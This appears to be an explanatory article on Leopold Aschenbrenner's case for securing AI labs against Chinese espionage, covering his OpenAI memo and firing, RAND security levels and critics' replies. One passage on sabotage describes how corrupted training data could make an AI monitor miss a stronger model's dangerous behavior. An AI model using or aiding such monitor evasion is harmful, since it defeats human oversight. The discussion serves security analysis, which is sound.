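# Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for locking down AI labs against state espionage

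## The security memo and the dismissal from OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner is an investor and former AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2023 until it dismissed him in the spring of 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or any other remote worker. He expects AGI within a few years and considers it a matter of national security. In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs: Security for AGI", he argues that American AI companies are leaving their models and research open to theft by the Chinese state.

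Aschenbrenner had already made a similar complaint inside OpenAI, in an unpublished 2023 memo. The memo reached members of the company's board, and he received a formal warning over it. He says that because of this warning, a separate disciplinary matter later led to his dismissal. Almost everything public about these events comes from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released the same day as the essays.

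Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia University as valedictorian at 19, and did economics research at Oxford and elsewhere. He then worked at the Future Fund, a foundation financed by Sam Bankman-Fried that collapsed along with his cryptocurrency business in November 2022. Aschenbrenner later joined OpenAI's superalignment team. At the time, companies steered their models largely by having people rate the answers, and the team was trying to find a method that would still work once AI systems produced output too complex for people to judge.

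After leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner started an investment firm, also named Situational Awareness, with early money from Patrick and John Collison, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman. It opened in July 2024, made enormous gains on AI stocks, and nearly failed two years later. Son (2026) reported in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* that the firm's assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion in July 2026, when it had to sell its leveraged stock bets to the hedge fund Citadel at a discount. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reported that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* estimated the fund's stake in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, at $5 billion in November 2026. Aschenbrenner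 therefore has a large financial interest in one of the labs whose security is in question, though the fund did not exist when the memo and the essays appeared.

### Weights, algorithmic secrets and the RAND levels

The memo concerned two kinds of asset. One was model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, explains that weights are such a good target because anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it, and can ignore the developer's restrictions on its use. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing alone, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

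Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models or training them more cheaply. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term "algorithmic insights", which also covers ways of running a finished model more efficiently. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, whereas a method may exist in code, in documents and in the heads of everyone who uses it. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough to give away in a conversation at a party. A thief can use stolen weights at once but gets only one model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips,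 data and engineers to use it.

The 2024 RAND report introduced a five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, which is now the usual way to discuss how well a lab protects its weights. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the level is meant to stop | Example of a measure added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers running completely untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication |
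| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store |
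| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

What Aschenbrenner calls state-proof security corresponds to SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that level "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

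### The memo and the warning

Aschenbrenner told Patel that his 2023 memo described OpenAI's security as "egregiously insufficient" to keep foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He first shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of people in the company's leadership, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had what he calls a major security incident, which he did not describe. He then sent the memo to a couple of board members.

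By Aschenbrenner's account, leadership made clear within days that it was unhappy. The board had apparently been pressing executives about security. Aschenbrenner received an official warning from human resources (HR) for sharing the memo with the board. He says the HR representative told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

OpenAI has confirmed that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns internally and with the board. Aschenbrenner is the only source for the favorable early reception, the link to an incident, the warning and the HR remark. Aschenbrenner concedes having been less than diplomatic, and probably annoying at times, about security.

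The HR remark may have had a legal background. Federal and California law prohibit OpenAI from denying people jobs because of their nationality, so HR would have had reason to be wary of a document that cast suspicion on Chinese colleagues, though nobody has shown that this memo did. The warning for going to the board is harder to explain. Patel suggested in the interview that the company might defend it by citing the chain of command, but he found it odd to treat directors as outsiders when their job is to check whether the company is following its mission.

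### The dismissal and the other document

The dismissal came months later. Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in The Information with *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. Hemmadi (2024) relayed it on April 12 in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* and named the other researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Silicon UK noted that the firings followed an internal investigation. It was not yet clear what either researcher had allegedly leaked.

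Aschenbrenner gave his answer in June, saying that a company lawyer had asked for a chat, which soon turned hostile. The lawyer asked about his views on AGI, how much security it needed and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether the superalignment team was loyal to the company, and what Aschenbrenner had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. (Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed the staff letter against the board.) The company then searched his digital records and found the alleged leak.

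The leak involved a brainstorming document, separate from the security memo, about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. He says this was normal practice at OpenAI, that the outside copy left out a reference to a future computing cluster, and that its link to internal slides did not work for outsiders. When asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line that gave 2027–2028 as the planning date for AGI and set no schedule for preparedness. Aschenbrenner considered that timeframe already public. OpenAI had announced the superalignment team in July 2023 with a four-year plan, which runs to 2027.

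According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI also had some smaller complaints. It faulted him for a lack of candor during the investigation, because he had not at first remembered who received the document. It also objected to his talking to outsiders, including someone at a think tank, about the prospect of AGI becoming a government project.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him it was firing him over the alleged leak, rather than giving him another warning, because it had already warned him over the memo. If his account is right, he would have kept his job had the memo never gone to the board. That is a serious charge, but a narrower one than the claim that OpenAI fired him for writing the memo.

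Several press accounts blur the distinction between the memo and the alleged leak as grounds for the dismissal. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* merges the two in its headline, though the article separates them and places the dismissal several months after the warning. Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* gives HR's objection to the memo as the reason for the firing and mentions the leak only afterwards. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, goes straight from the memo to the firing and identifies the recipients of the alleged leak as journalists, whereas Aschenbrenner says they were three researchers.

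OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner just before the "cliff", when a new employee's first block of shares vests. The company still offered the equity, worth close to a million dollars, if Aschenbrenner signed an exit agreement, but Aschenbrenner refused. Patel suggested that signing would have prevented the interview, and Aschenbrenner thought that quite possible.

### OpenAI's replies and the 2023 breach

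OpenAI denies that it dismissed Aschenbrenner for raising security concerns. In June 2024, a spokesperson told Business Insider that the issues Aschenbrenner had raised internally and with the board were not the reason for the dismissal. The spokesperson said the company shared Aschenbrenner's "commitment to building safe AGI" but disagreed with "many of the claims" Aschenbrenner had since made about its work. In July, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns and that they had not led to the separation.

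As quoted, these replies do not mention the HR warning, the alleged remark about racism or the contents of the shared document. They may also contradict Aschenbrenner less than they seem to. A company could hold that it punished a leak and counted an earlier warning about conduct against the employee, but never penalized the concerns themselves. Aschenbrenner would reject that distinction, since the conduct in question was raising those concerns with the board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, read the episode as probable retaliation against a whistleblower, but reminded readers that they had only one side of the story.

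The July article in the Times, which The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), also revealed that early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its AI, so this was a theft of algorithmic secrets, or fragments of them, and not of weights. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual without known ties to a foreign government, and saw no threat to national security.

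Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. By the time he spoke, OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

This breach may not be the incident that sent Aschenbrenner to the board, although the Times treats them as the same when it reports that he "alluded to the breach" on a podcast. The Times puts the breach before the memo, but in Aschenbrenner's telling he had already written the memo when the incident prompted him to give it to the board. The vesting date also makes it harder to treat the two as the same. If his cliff fell one year after he started, as is usual, he joined around April 2023 at the earliest, and a memo written after that could hardly have preceded a hack from early that year. Either the incident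 was a different one, or one of the accounts has the order wrong. Patel's transcript once carried a link at this point in the conversation, but a footnote now explains that the linked item was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, without identifying the right one.

### What the unpublished memo leaves open

Without the memo, outsiders cannot tell how damning it was. "Egregiously insufficient" could mean that OpenAI lacked ordinary SL2 or SL3 protections, a failing particular to OpenAI. It could also mean that OpenAI could not withstand a determined intelligence service, which was true of every AI company in 2023. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the company would not make the trade-offs needed even for "basic measures". This supports the first, more damaging reading, but he was recalling events after he had been fired.

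The memo's text would also show whether Aschenbrenner wrote about the CCP's intelligence services or about colleagues with ties to China. The reported HR remark is hard to judge without knowing that. A date on the memo would help resolve the questions about the breach. The evidence for why OpenAI dismissed him would instead be the written warning and the company's record of the final meeting, and it has published neither.

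## Aschenbrenner's argument, step by step

The memo remains unpublished, but Aschenbrenner made the case for better security in public in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*. The chapter relies on other essays in the series for its assumptions about AGI and war. With those assumptions included, the argument runs as follows:

1. AGI may arrive around 2027, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) soon after.
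2. Whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.
3. Intelligence services can steal almost anything they make a top priority.
4. American labs protect their models and research about as well as an ordinary start-up would.
5. China can train and run large models, so it can use what it steals.
6. China can therefore erase the American lead, and with it the time needed to make superintelligence safe.

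Aschenbrenner concludes that the labs must tighten security at once and that the government must eventually take over much of the job.

The date comes from the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "From GPT-4 to AGI," which extrapolates two trends. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing roughly 3.2-fold a year, or about half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms had been cutting the computing needed for a given result at about the same rate. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that by the end of 2027 the two together would amount to a 100,000-fold increase over GPT-4, about as big a jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" but admitted to large error bars, mainly because the labs were running out of internet text to train on. Once AI could do AI research, a decade of progress in algorithms might take a year or less,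 which Aschenbrenner calls the intelligence explosion.

Another chapter of *Situational Awareness* supports the military premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition, 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, destroyed much of the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AIs would do decades of weapons research in that time. The war is good evidence of what a 30-year lead can do, but whether AI could produce such a lead in three years depends entirely on the intelligence explosion.

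### What spies can do, and what the labs do

Aschenbrenner lists some fifteen feats of espionage and hacking. Attackers have broken into iPhones with nothing but a phone number, infiltrated an atomic weapons program whose computers had no outside connection, and taken 22 million security clearance files from the US government. They did all this in ordinary times. Once the CCP understands how much AGI matters, Aschenbrenner expects it to spend billions of dollars, assign thousands of people and perhaps even use special forces. A list of successes cannot show how often such operations fail, but it makes it hard to believe a start-up could resist them for long.

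Aschenbrenner describes the labs as easy to spy on. He writes that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with practically no background checks. Labs kept material on online services that were easy to hack, employees talked about their work at parties, and passers-by could look in through office windows. The chapter also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed, without giving evidence, that China was already downloading all American AI research every night.

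Apart from an indictment over stolen Google code, the main document Aschenbrenner cites on the state of lab security is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024. It sets out security levels from 0 to 4, and Aschenbrenner writes that Google admits to being at level 0. Google does not say this outright. It labels level 0 "Status quo" and describes it as "industry standard" controls, such as multifactor authentication, basic access control and staged attacks by its own testers. "Status quo" could mean the industry's practice, but Google's own is the more natural reading. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also reads it that way. Its author had expected Google to be at level 2 or 3.

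If that reading is right, the admission is serious. Google equates its level 1 with roughly SL3 on the RAND scale, so level 0 would not be enough to stop a cybercrime syndicate. But Google planned to raise security as its models approached dangerous capabilities, and to pause development or deployment if the protections were not ready. Aschenbrenner agrees that the weights of 2024 were not yet worth much to a thief. He and Google disagree about whether a company can catch up in time. Google's levels also cover only weights, so they don't show how well it protects algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner considers the more urgent problem.

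### Weights later, secrets now

Stealing GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have done little for China without the methods behind them. Weights become decisive close to AGI. Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research, just before an intelligence explosion. China could use copies of it to start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. Terrorists and rogue states could steal the weights too, which is a reason to protect them even if there is no race with China.

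Preparations still have to start early. Secure data centers need new hardware and designs, which Aschenbrenner expects to take years of trial and error. A lab that started too late would have to choose between building AGI that China could steal and pausing while its lead ran out.

Aschenbrenner argues that algorithmic secrets matter immediately because the labs may already be developing the key methods for AGI. Labs had published most of their methods until a couple of years before the essays, which helps explain why Chinese and open-source models were fairly good. He expected a much wider gap now that the leading labs had stopped publishing. Those labs were also looking for a way past the shortage of training text, such as having models learn from trial and error or from machine-generated data. A rival without the solution would be unable to progress, however many chips it had.

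Some people doubt that a stolen recipe is enough, since much of the skill in training a large model is never written down. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese labs already have the engineering skill but would lack the recipe, which an employee could pass on in an hour-long call. In the interview, Patel asked why Chinese engineers couldn't work out the recipe themselves if they could work out the hard engineering. Aschenbrenner said, "I don't know," and turned to the story of Germany's wartime nuclear program.

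### Did secrecy about graphite stop the German bomb?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 the main candidates were graphite and heavy water. Aschenbrenner, drawing on Richard Rhodes's book *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that Enrico Fermi found graphite would work and that Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to keep the result secret. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite's absorption incorrectly. The Germans had no American figure to check against, so they chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project.

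Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the German reports and concluded instead that the bigger problem was boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons. Bothe's graphite was the purest that Germany made in large quantities, but it contained more boron than any graphite in Fermi's experiments. Bothe did get the number wrong, largely because he underestimated how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, but Fermi relied on the same faulty value.

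Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months, without American help. When the German army reviewed the program in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Coke, the raw material, was also very scarce, and the steel industry needed it.

The Germans would not have learned much from Fermi's secret. His 1940 figure for the absorption of pure carbon matched the one Werner Heisenberg had predicted for the German army in 1939, and Park and colleagues think Fermi almost certainly arrived at it by mistake. The Americans themselves nearly gave up on graphite. They kept it because the project's physicists learned in the winter of 1941–42 about an unusually pure coke from an oil company in Pennsylvania.

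A published result might still have encouraged the Germans to keep looking, so secrecy may have helped a little. But if Park and colleagues are right, the decisive American advantage was a raw material. If so, the episode supports controlling chip exports more than keeping methods secret, and it leaves Patel's question unanswered.

### How much computing a lead is worth

The stronger argument for secrecy is that a lead in algorithms reduces the computing a lab needs. If algorithms improve by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, a lab whose methods are *t* years ahead needs 10^(0.5*t*) times less computing than its rival to get the same result.

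| Lead in methods | Equivalent advantage in computing |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 3 years | 32 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

The rate of 0.5 OOMs a year comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2021 and from a rougher estimate for language models. It is close to the 0.45 OOMs a year implied by the eight-month halving time in RAND's follow-up report.

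Aschenbrenner says that algorithmic secrets could be worth a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. By this formula, that means a lead of two to four years. He estimates that American export controls on chips perhaps triple the cost of computing for Chinese labs. A lead in methods must last a little over eleven months to be worth that much. If the lead is shorter, the export controls matter more.

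The estimate for export controls is uncertain, and Aschenbrenner gives reasons elsewhere to think it is too high. Manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips make up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data center. Tripling the manufacturing cost would therefore make the data center at most about 24% more expensive, not counting the extra electricity that weaker chips use. A lead of just over two months would be worth as much as that increase.

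The argument therefore depends on how long the lead would last without theft. Aschenbrenner told Patel that it would last two years if the labs locked down, because America has much better scientists. That is a judgment about talent that the formula cannot confirm. If Chinese labs would find the same methods within a few months anyway, secrecy would protect little. If progress instead depends on one new idea that China cannot find, no amount of computing would make up for not having it, and the formula understates the secret's value.

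### What the labs would have to do

Aschenbrenner argues that the labs' security only has to stay ahead of China's espionage effort at any given time, so he does not ask for military-grade security immediately. He thinks the CCP probably did not yet take AGI seriously enough in 2024 to make an all-out effort. He told Patel that if the labs had been secure, it would probably have been better to keep quiet to avoid alerting the CCP.

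For now, Aschenbrenner argues, the labs should guard their secrets the way secretive hedge funds do, or the way Google protects customer data. At some trading firms, an employee could give away most of the firm's edge in an hour's conversation, yet these firms keep their secrets for years. He thinks that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough. The lab could vet them, monitor them closely and keep each group's work from the others. Private companies could do this themselves, and it might be enough against ordinary economic espionage.

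An all-out Chinese effort would call for much more:

- data centers with no outside network connection and guards like those at the most secure military bases
- researchers with security clearances, working in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave
- encryption in the chips themselves, and close checks on the whole hardware supply chain
- approval from several people before anyone can run code
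- constant attempts by the National Security Agency (NSA) to break in.

These measures would have to cover the data centers that run finished models as well as those that train them. Aschenbrenner expects the ones that run models to be much larger. During an intelligence explosion, labs would be under great pressure to run automated researchers in them, so these data centers would also hold the most valuable weights.

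Aschenbrenner believes that only the government can provide this level of protection. It can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centers with force. The NSA also knows far more about state attacks than any company does, and state hackers regularly breach even Microsoft. An unnamed security expert cited in the chapter thought China could probably steal AGI weights even after a private crash security program, if this were its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the risk below 10%.

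Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's own security record is a weak point. The 22 million stolen clearance files were taken from the government. Its legal powers, such as the power to jail spies, are still a good argument for involving it, since companies lack them, but they do not show that it has to run the research. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that security alone is reason enough for a government AGI project, but leaves its form open. It could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or be a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the state. Aschenbrenner expected it to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

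### Would a lockdown slow America down too much?

Aschenbrenner argues that security is worth some lost speed, because America would do better to build its lead at 90% of full speed and keep it than to go at full speed and have China steal everything. An individual lab may still refuse to take precautions, since it would fall behind American rivals that didn't take them, which is a good reason to require them of all the labs at once. Aschenbrenner adds that the government will eventually demand a crackdown anyway, and that it will hurt less if the labs have prepared for it.

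The 90% and the 0% are both assumptions, and the result changes with them. Suppose a year of unrestricted research produces 100 units of progress. The table shows how many units America keeps as an advantage after theft. Each row assumes a different share of the research that China could steal and use if the labs did nothing to prevent theft.

| Share China gains without a lockdown | No lockdown | 90% speed, all theft stopped | 90% speed, half of theft stopped | 50% speed, all theft stopped |
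|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 90 | 45 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 90 | 67.5 | 50 |
| 20% | 80 | 90 | 81 | 50 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 85.5 | 50 |

The top row shows Aschenbrenner's comparison. If a lockdown slows research by only 10%, the argument holds under much less extreme assumptions. Stopping just half of the theft is then worthwhile as long as China would otherwise gain more than about 18%. But if security cuts research speed in half, even a perfect lockdown is worthwhile only if China would otherwise gain more than 50%. China's gain could be well below 100% if its labs lacked the chips to use what they stole, or would soon have made the same discoveries themselves.

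A 10% loss is believable if labs adopt hedge-fund practices, but much harder to believe if researchers are confined to secure rooms and forbidden to discuss most of their work. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argues that state-proof security would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot". The case for measures that slow research little is therefore strong, while the case for stricter ones depends on how much China would gain from espionage.

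### Would America stay ahead anyway?

Others think America could tolerate some leaks because it would still be faster. Aschenbrenner considers this far too risky. China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it might build the largest data centers first. It might also be less cautious. If both countries had equal models, those advantages could be enough for China to win. Russia, Iran and North Korea could also steal from careless labs.

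Aschenbrenner thinks even a narrow American win would be dangerous, because the United States would have to rush if it led by only one or two months. A lead of one or two years would let it take an extra six months to make sure it could control superintelligence, or offer China a deal from a position of strength.

Security can preserve that time, but it cannot ensure that anyone uses it for safety. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in the chapter on the government project that competition may push every lab to race ahead, and that the labs would have to coordinate to slow down. The safety argument therefore requires both strong security and a government or an agreement that can make the labs wait.

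### The prediction

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. Elsewhere in the chapter he writes more cautiously that, without better security, America "may well" irreversibly supply China with these breakthroughs.

For the prediction to come true, an American lab had to make a key breakthrough and keep it unpublished, and the secret then had to reach the Chinese state. Public evidence may not settle whether this happened. Chinese labs could have built good models by finding the method themselves, reading about it or relying on distillation, so good models would not prove a theft, and a competent spy leaves no public trace that would reveal one. Aschenbrenner did not say which breakthroughs would count as key.

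The deadline for securing model weights is later. Aschenbrenner wrote that the labs were not on track to protect the weights even from North Korea by the time they built AGI, which could be 2027 on the chapter's timeline.

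## Supporters, critics and where they disagree

Many of Aschenbrenner's critics accept that the labs could not keep out a determined intelligence service. They disagree about how much security is worth the drawbacks, and whether the danger of theft is a reason to hurry towards AGI or to hold back.

### Agreement that the labs are exposed

Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, rejects much of the essay series but is in "violent agreement" with its case for better cybersecurity. He splits that case into claims and gives each a rough probability.

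| Claim | Mowshowitz's probability |
|---|---|
| A state could easily break into the labs | 95% |
| Until that changes, China will get what the labs develop, and America will lose its lead | 85% |
| At some point, stolen weights would let a thief build weapons of mass destruction | 90% |
| The algorithmic secrets of 2024 will matter for building far more advanced AI | 45% |
| The government must help the labs with security | 85% |
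| The government must insist on better security | 95% |

Mowshowitz's 45% stands out because Aschenbrenner considers algorithmic secrets the most urgent thing to protect. Mowshowitz would put it much higher if the rest of Aschenbrenner's forecast were right, but he suspects Aschenbrenner overrates current methods and underrates current models. He would still tighten security immediately, even if AGI were far off.

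Marc Andreessen goes further. In a remark quoted in *Situational Awareness*, he assumes that China is getting nightly downloads from the labs. He compares their security to Swiss cheese and suggests that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a government-backed project might work, also calls all the leading labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Weak security doesn't prove that a break-in has happened. But if spies are already inside the labs, better security would come too late to protect existing methods, and the labs would first have to find the spies.

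Other supporters are working on the remedy. Thiergart and Phil Reiner lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to give American labs the option of SL5 security within three years (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the effort to reach SL5 was "probably about three years late".

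### Insecurity as a reason to slow down

*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that America should not let its labs push the frontier until they can resist state hackers. American labs often justify racing by the need to stay ahead of China, but Harjas argues that if China can steal an AI that does the work of a top researcher, the labs will have built it for both countries. They would then have "no lead to burn" on safety just when they needed one.

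Aschenbrenner shares the fear of theft but also fears that a pause would use up America's lead over China. Which danger is greater depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American advances. If they mostly follow American labs, a pause in American work slows them too, and the lead shrinks little. If they can advance on their own, they gain ground for as long as the pause lasts.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, also wants the labs to make security a top priority. But Bensinger thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence, and he wants an international alliance to prohibit it. As a first step, governments could confine leading AI development to a few computing clusters, with the same monitoring for every country that signs. Those clusters would need strong protection against theft, so Bensinger's plan would require much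 of the security Aschenbrenner wants.

Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would be impossible to reach and would not hold. Bensinger thinks Aschenbrenner's plan would almost certainly end in disaster. Mowshowitz worries that both objections may be right.

### What a lockdown could cost

Aschenbrenner's example of a 10% slowdown applies equally to all research, but strict security could slow safety research more than the rest. Much safety research consists of probing the most capable model available, for instance by training it in different ways or looking for gaps in the systems that monitor it. Researchers need broad access to do this, and each person with access adds to the risk of a leak. Under strict rules, they would wait for approval before many experiments and might be unable to export results that reveal too much about the weights, which would especially hamper research into how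 models work inside. A year's lead would then allow less safety research than a year at the normal pace.

Thiergart wants SL5 but doubts that the labs can reach it by copying secret government programs. Security clearances take too long, and many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. Dividing research into sealed compartments would reduce productivity too much, and few leading engineers would move to a data center in the desert. Thiergart also considers it an open question whether a lab could keep running models for users under SL5.

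These objections are to Aschenbrenner's methods rather than his goal, but they still weaken his plan, because compartments are its main defense against an employee who gives away a method in an hour-long call. Time is another problem. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment, which gives companies little incentive to attempt it alone.

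A lab that prevented all theft might still be vulnerable to sabotage by a hostile state. Thiergart warns that if China and America were level when AI took over AI research, each would have a strong incentive to sabotage the other's models, and the victim might never make up the lost time. Sabotage may also be easier than theft, because a thief has to get terabytes of weights out of the building, whereas a saboteur could corrupt some of the large amounts of training data that a lab has to bring in. The corrupted data could make an AI assigned to monitor a more powerful one miss dangerous behavior, which could lead to a catastrophe. The risk of sabotage is a reason for more security, but the chapter hardly discusses the kind needed, which is checking what goes into a model as well as what comes out.

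In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan suspects that better security could worsen the race to build AGI. Nobody would gain much by paying to train a model that anyone could steal. But if theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the others, so all of them would have more reason to invest and hurry.

Jordan admits that investors do not behave this way. They had just put $40 billion into OpenAI, although a state could almost certainly steal its models. Investors probably accept this risk because a foreign intelligence service with a copy of a model does not take away OpenAI's customers. If so, better security would have little effect on private investment, though it could still encourage governments to spend more on a race. Jordan also leaves out misuse by criminals and terrorists, and concedes that this risk makes the case for security much stronger.

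### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Some critics think that by describing AI as a contest with China, Aschenbrenner is helping to start the race he predicts. They draw on a 2023 study by Nathan Sears of ten issues presented as threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that governments tend to fail against such threats when they treat them mainly as matters of national security. They then rely on deterrence and military strength, whereas a threat to everyone calls for mutual restraint. Sam Harsimony, in another reply that Mowshowitz quotes, points out that Chinese officials can read the essays too.

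The historical cases are suggestive but not conclusive. Intense rivalry can make governments both talk about national security and reject agreements, so the talk may not be what made the agreements fail. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer also gave no country a military advantage, whereas Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive one.

Aschenbrenner wants a deal with China, but told Patel that it would be possible only if America had a clear lead. He based this on nuclear arms control. After the nuclear powers cut their arsenals from about 60,000 warheads to 10,000, cheating gained them little, because even thousands of extra warheads would not have changed the balance, whereas a single secret bomb would have changed it completely if they had agreed on zero.

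Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement to slow work on AGI would be unstable, as would an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons. If the two countries were evenly matched, either could win by breaking its promise and getting three months ahead. He argues that if America had a clear lead, China would have good reason to accept a deal that gave it a share of the benefits, set a ratio of computing power between the two countries and included an American promise not to use superintelligence against it.

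Patel replied that cheating would be easier to detect than with warheads, because satellites can see data centers and the power they draw. A country that caught another cheating could destroy its data centers with missiles. Aschenbrenner answered that this vulnerability would tempt the losing side to strike first, so America might have to protect its data centers by threatening nuclear retaliation.

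Patel then asked why China would not invade Taiwan or attack an American data center once it saw that it was losing. Aschenbrenner did not rule out either. This is a serious weakness in the plan, because a lead big enough to make China negotiate could also make it desperate. Secure labs would add to the pressure by closing off espionage, a less violent way to catch up.

The United States and China may be able to begin talks without a clear lead. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Four days before Trump's remark, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an intelligence explosion. But China's record of the meeting gave few details, and the journal did not call for slowing down. Both statements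 fall far short of an agreement by both countries to hold back when they are close to superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner considers unworkable without a lead.

### Does secrecy gain much time?

Patel doubted that secrecy would hold China back for long. If the next important method is simple enough to fit on a napkin, he argued, Chinese researchers should be able to find it themselves. If it depends on the intuition of someone like Alec Radford, a leading OpenAI researcher, a thief would have little to copy. Export controls might also force Chinese labs to rewrite stolen code for different chips.

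Aschenbrenner replied that the basic idea is quick to explain but that making it work takes many details. Those details are the best answer to Patel, because a page of instructions that took thousands of failed experiments to write can still be easy to copy, and a thief wouldn't have to run the experiments. But a rival with enough chips and good researchers could eventually run them too, so keeping the details secret would only delay that rival.

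Patel expected stolen AI secrets to make very little difference. He argued that several people invented the light bulb at around the same time, and that the next step in AI might be just as obvious to everyone working on it. He also retold a story about the Soviet bomb from the historian Richard Rhodes. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, ordered the project's lead scientist to copy the American design. When the scientist objected that a different design would be better, Beria threatened his family. Patel took this as a sign that the Soviets did not need the American design. But the story also shows why a government might want stolen plans even when its own scientists have good ideas, since Beria could be sure that the American bomb worked.

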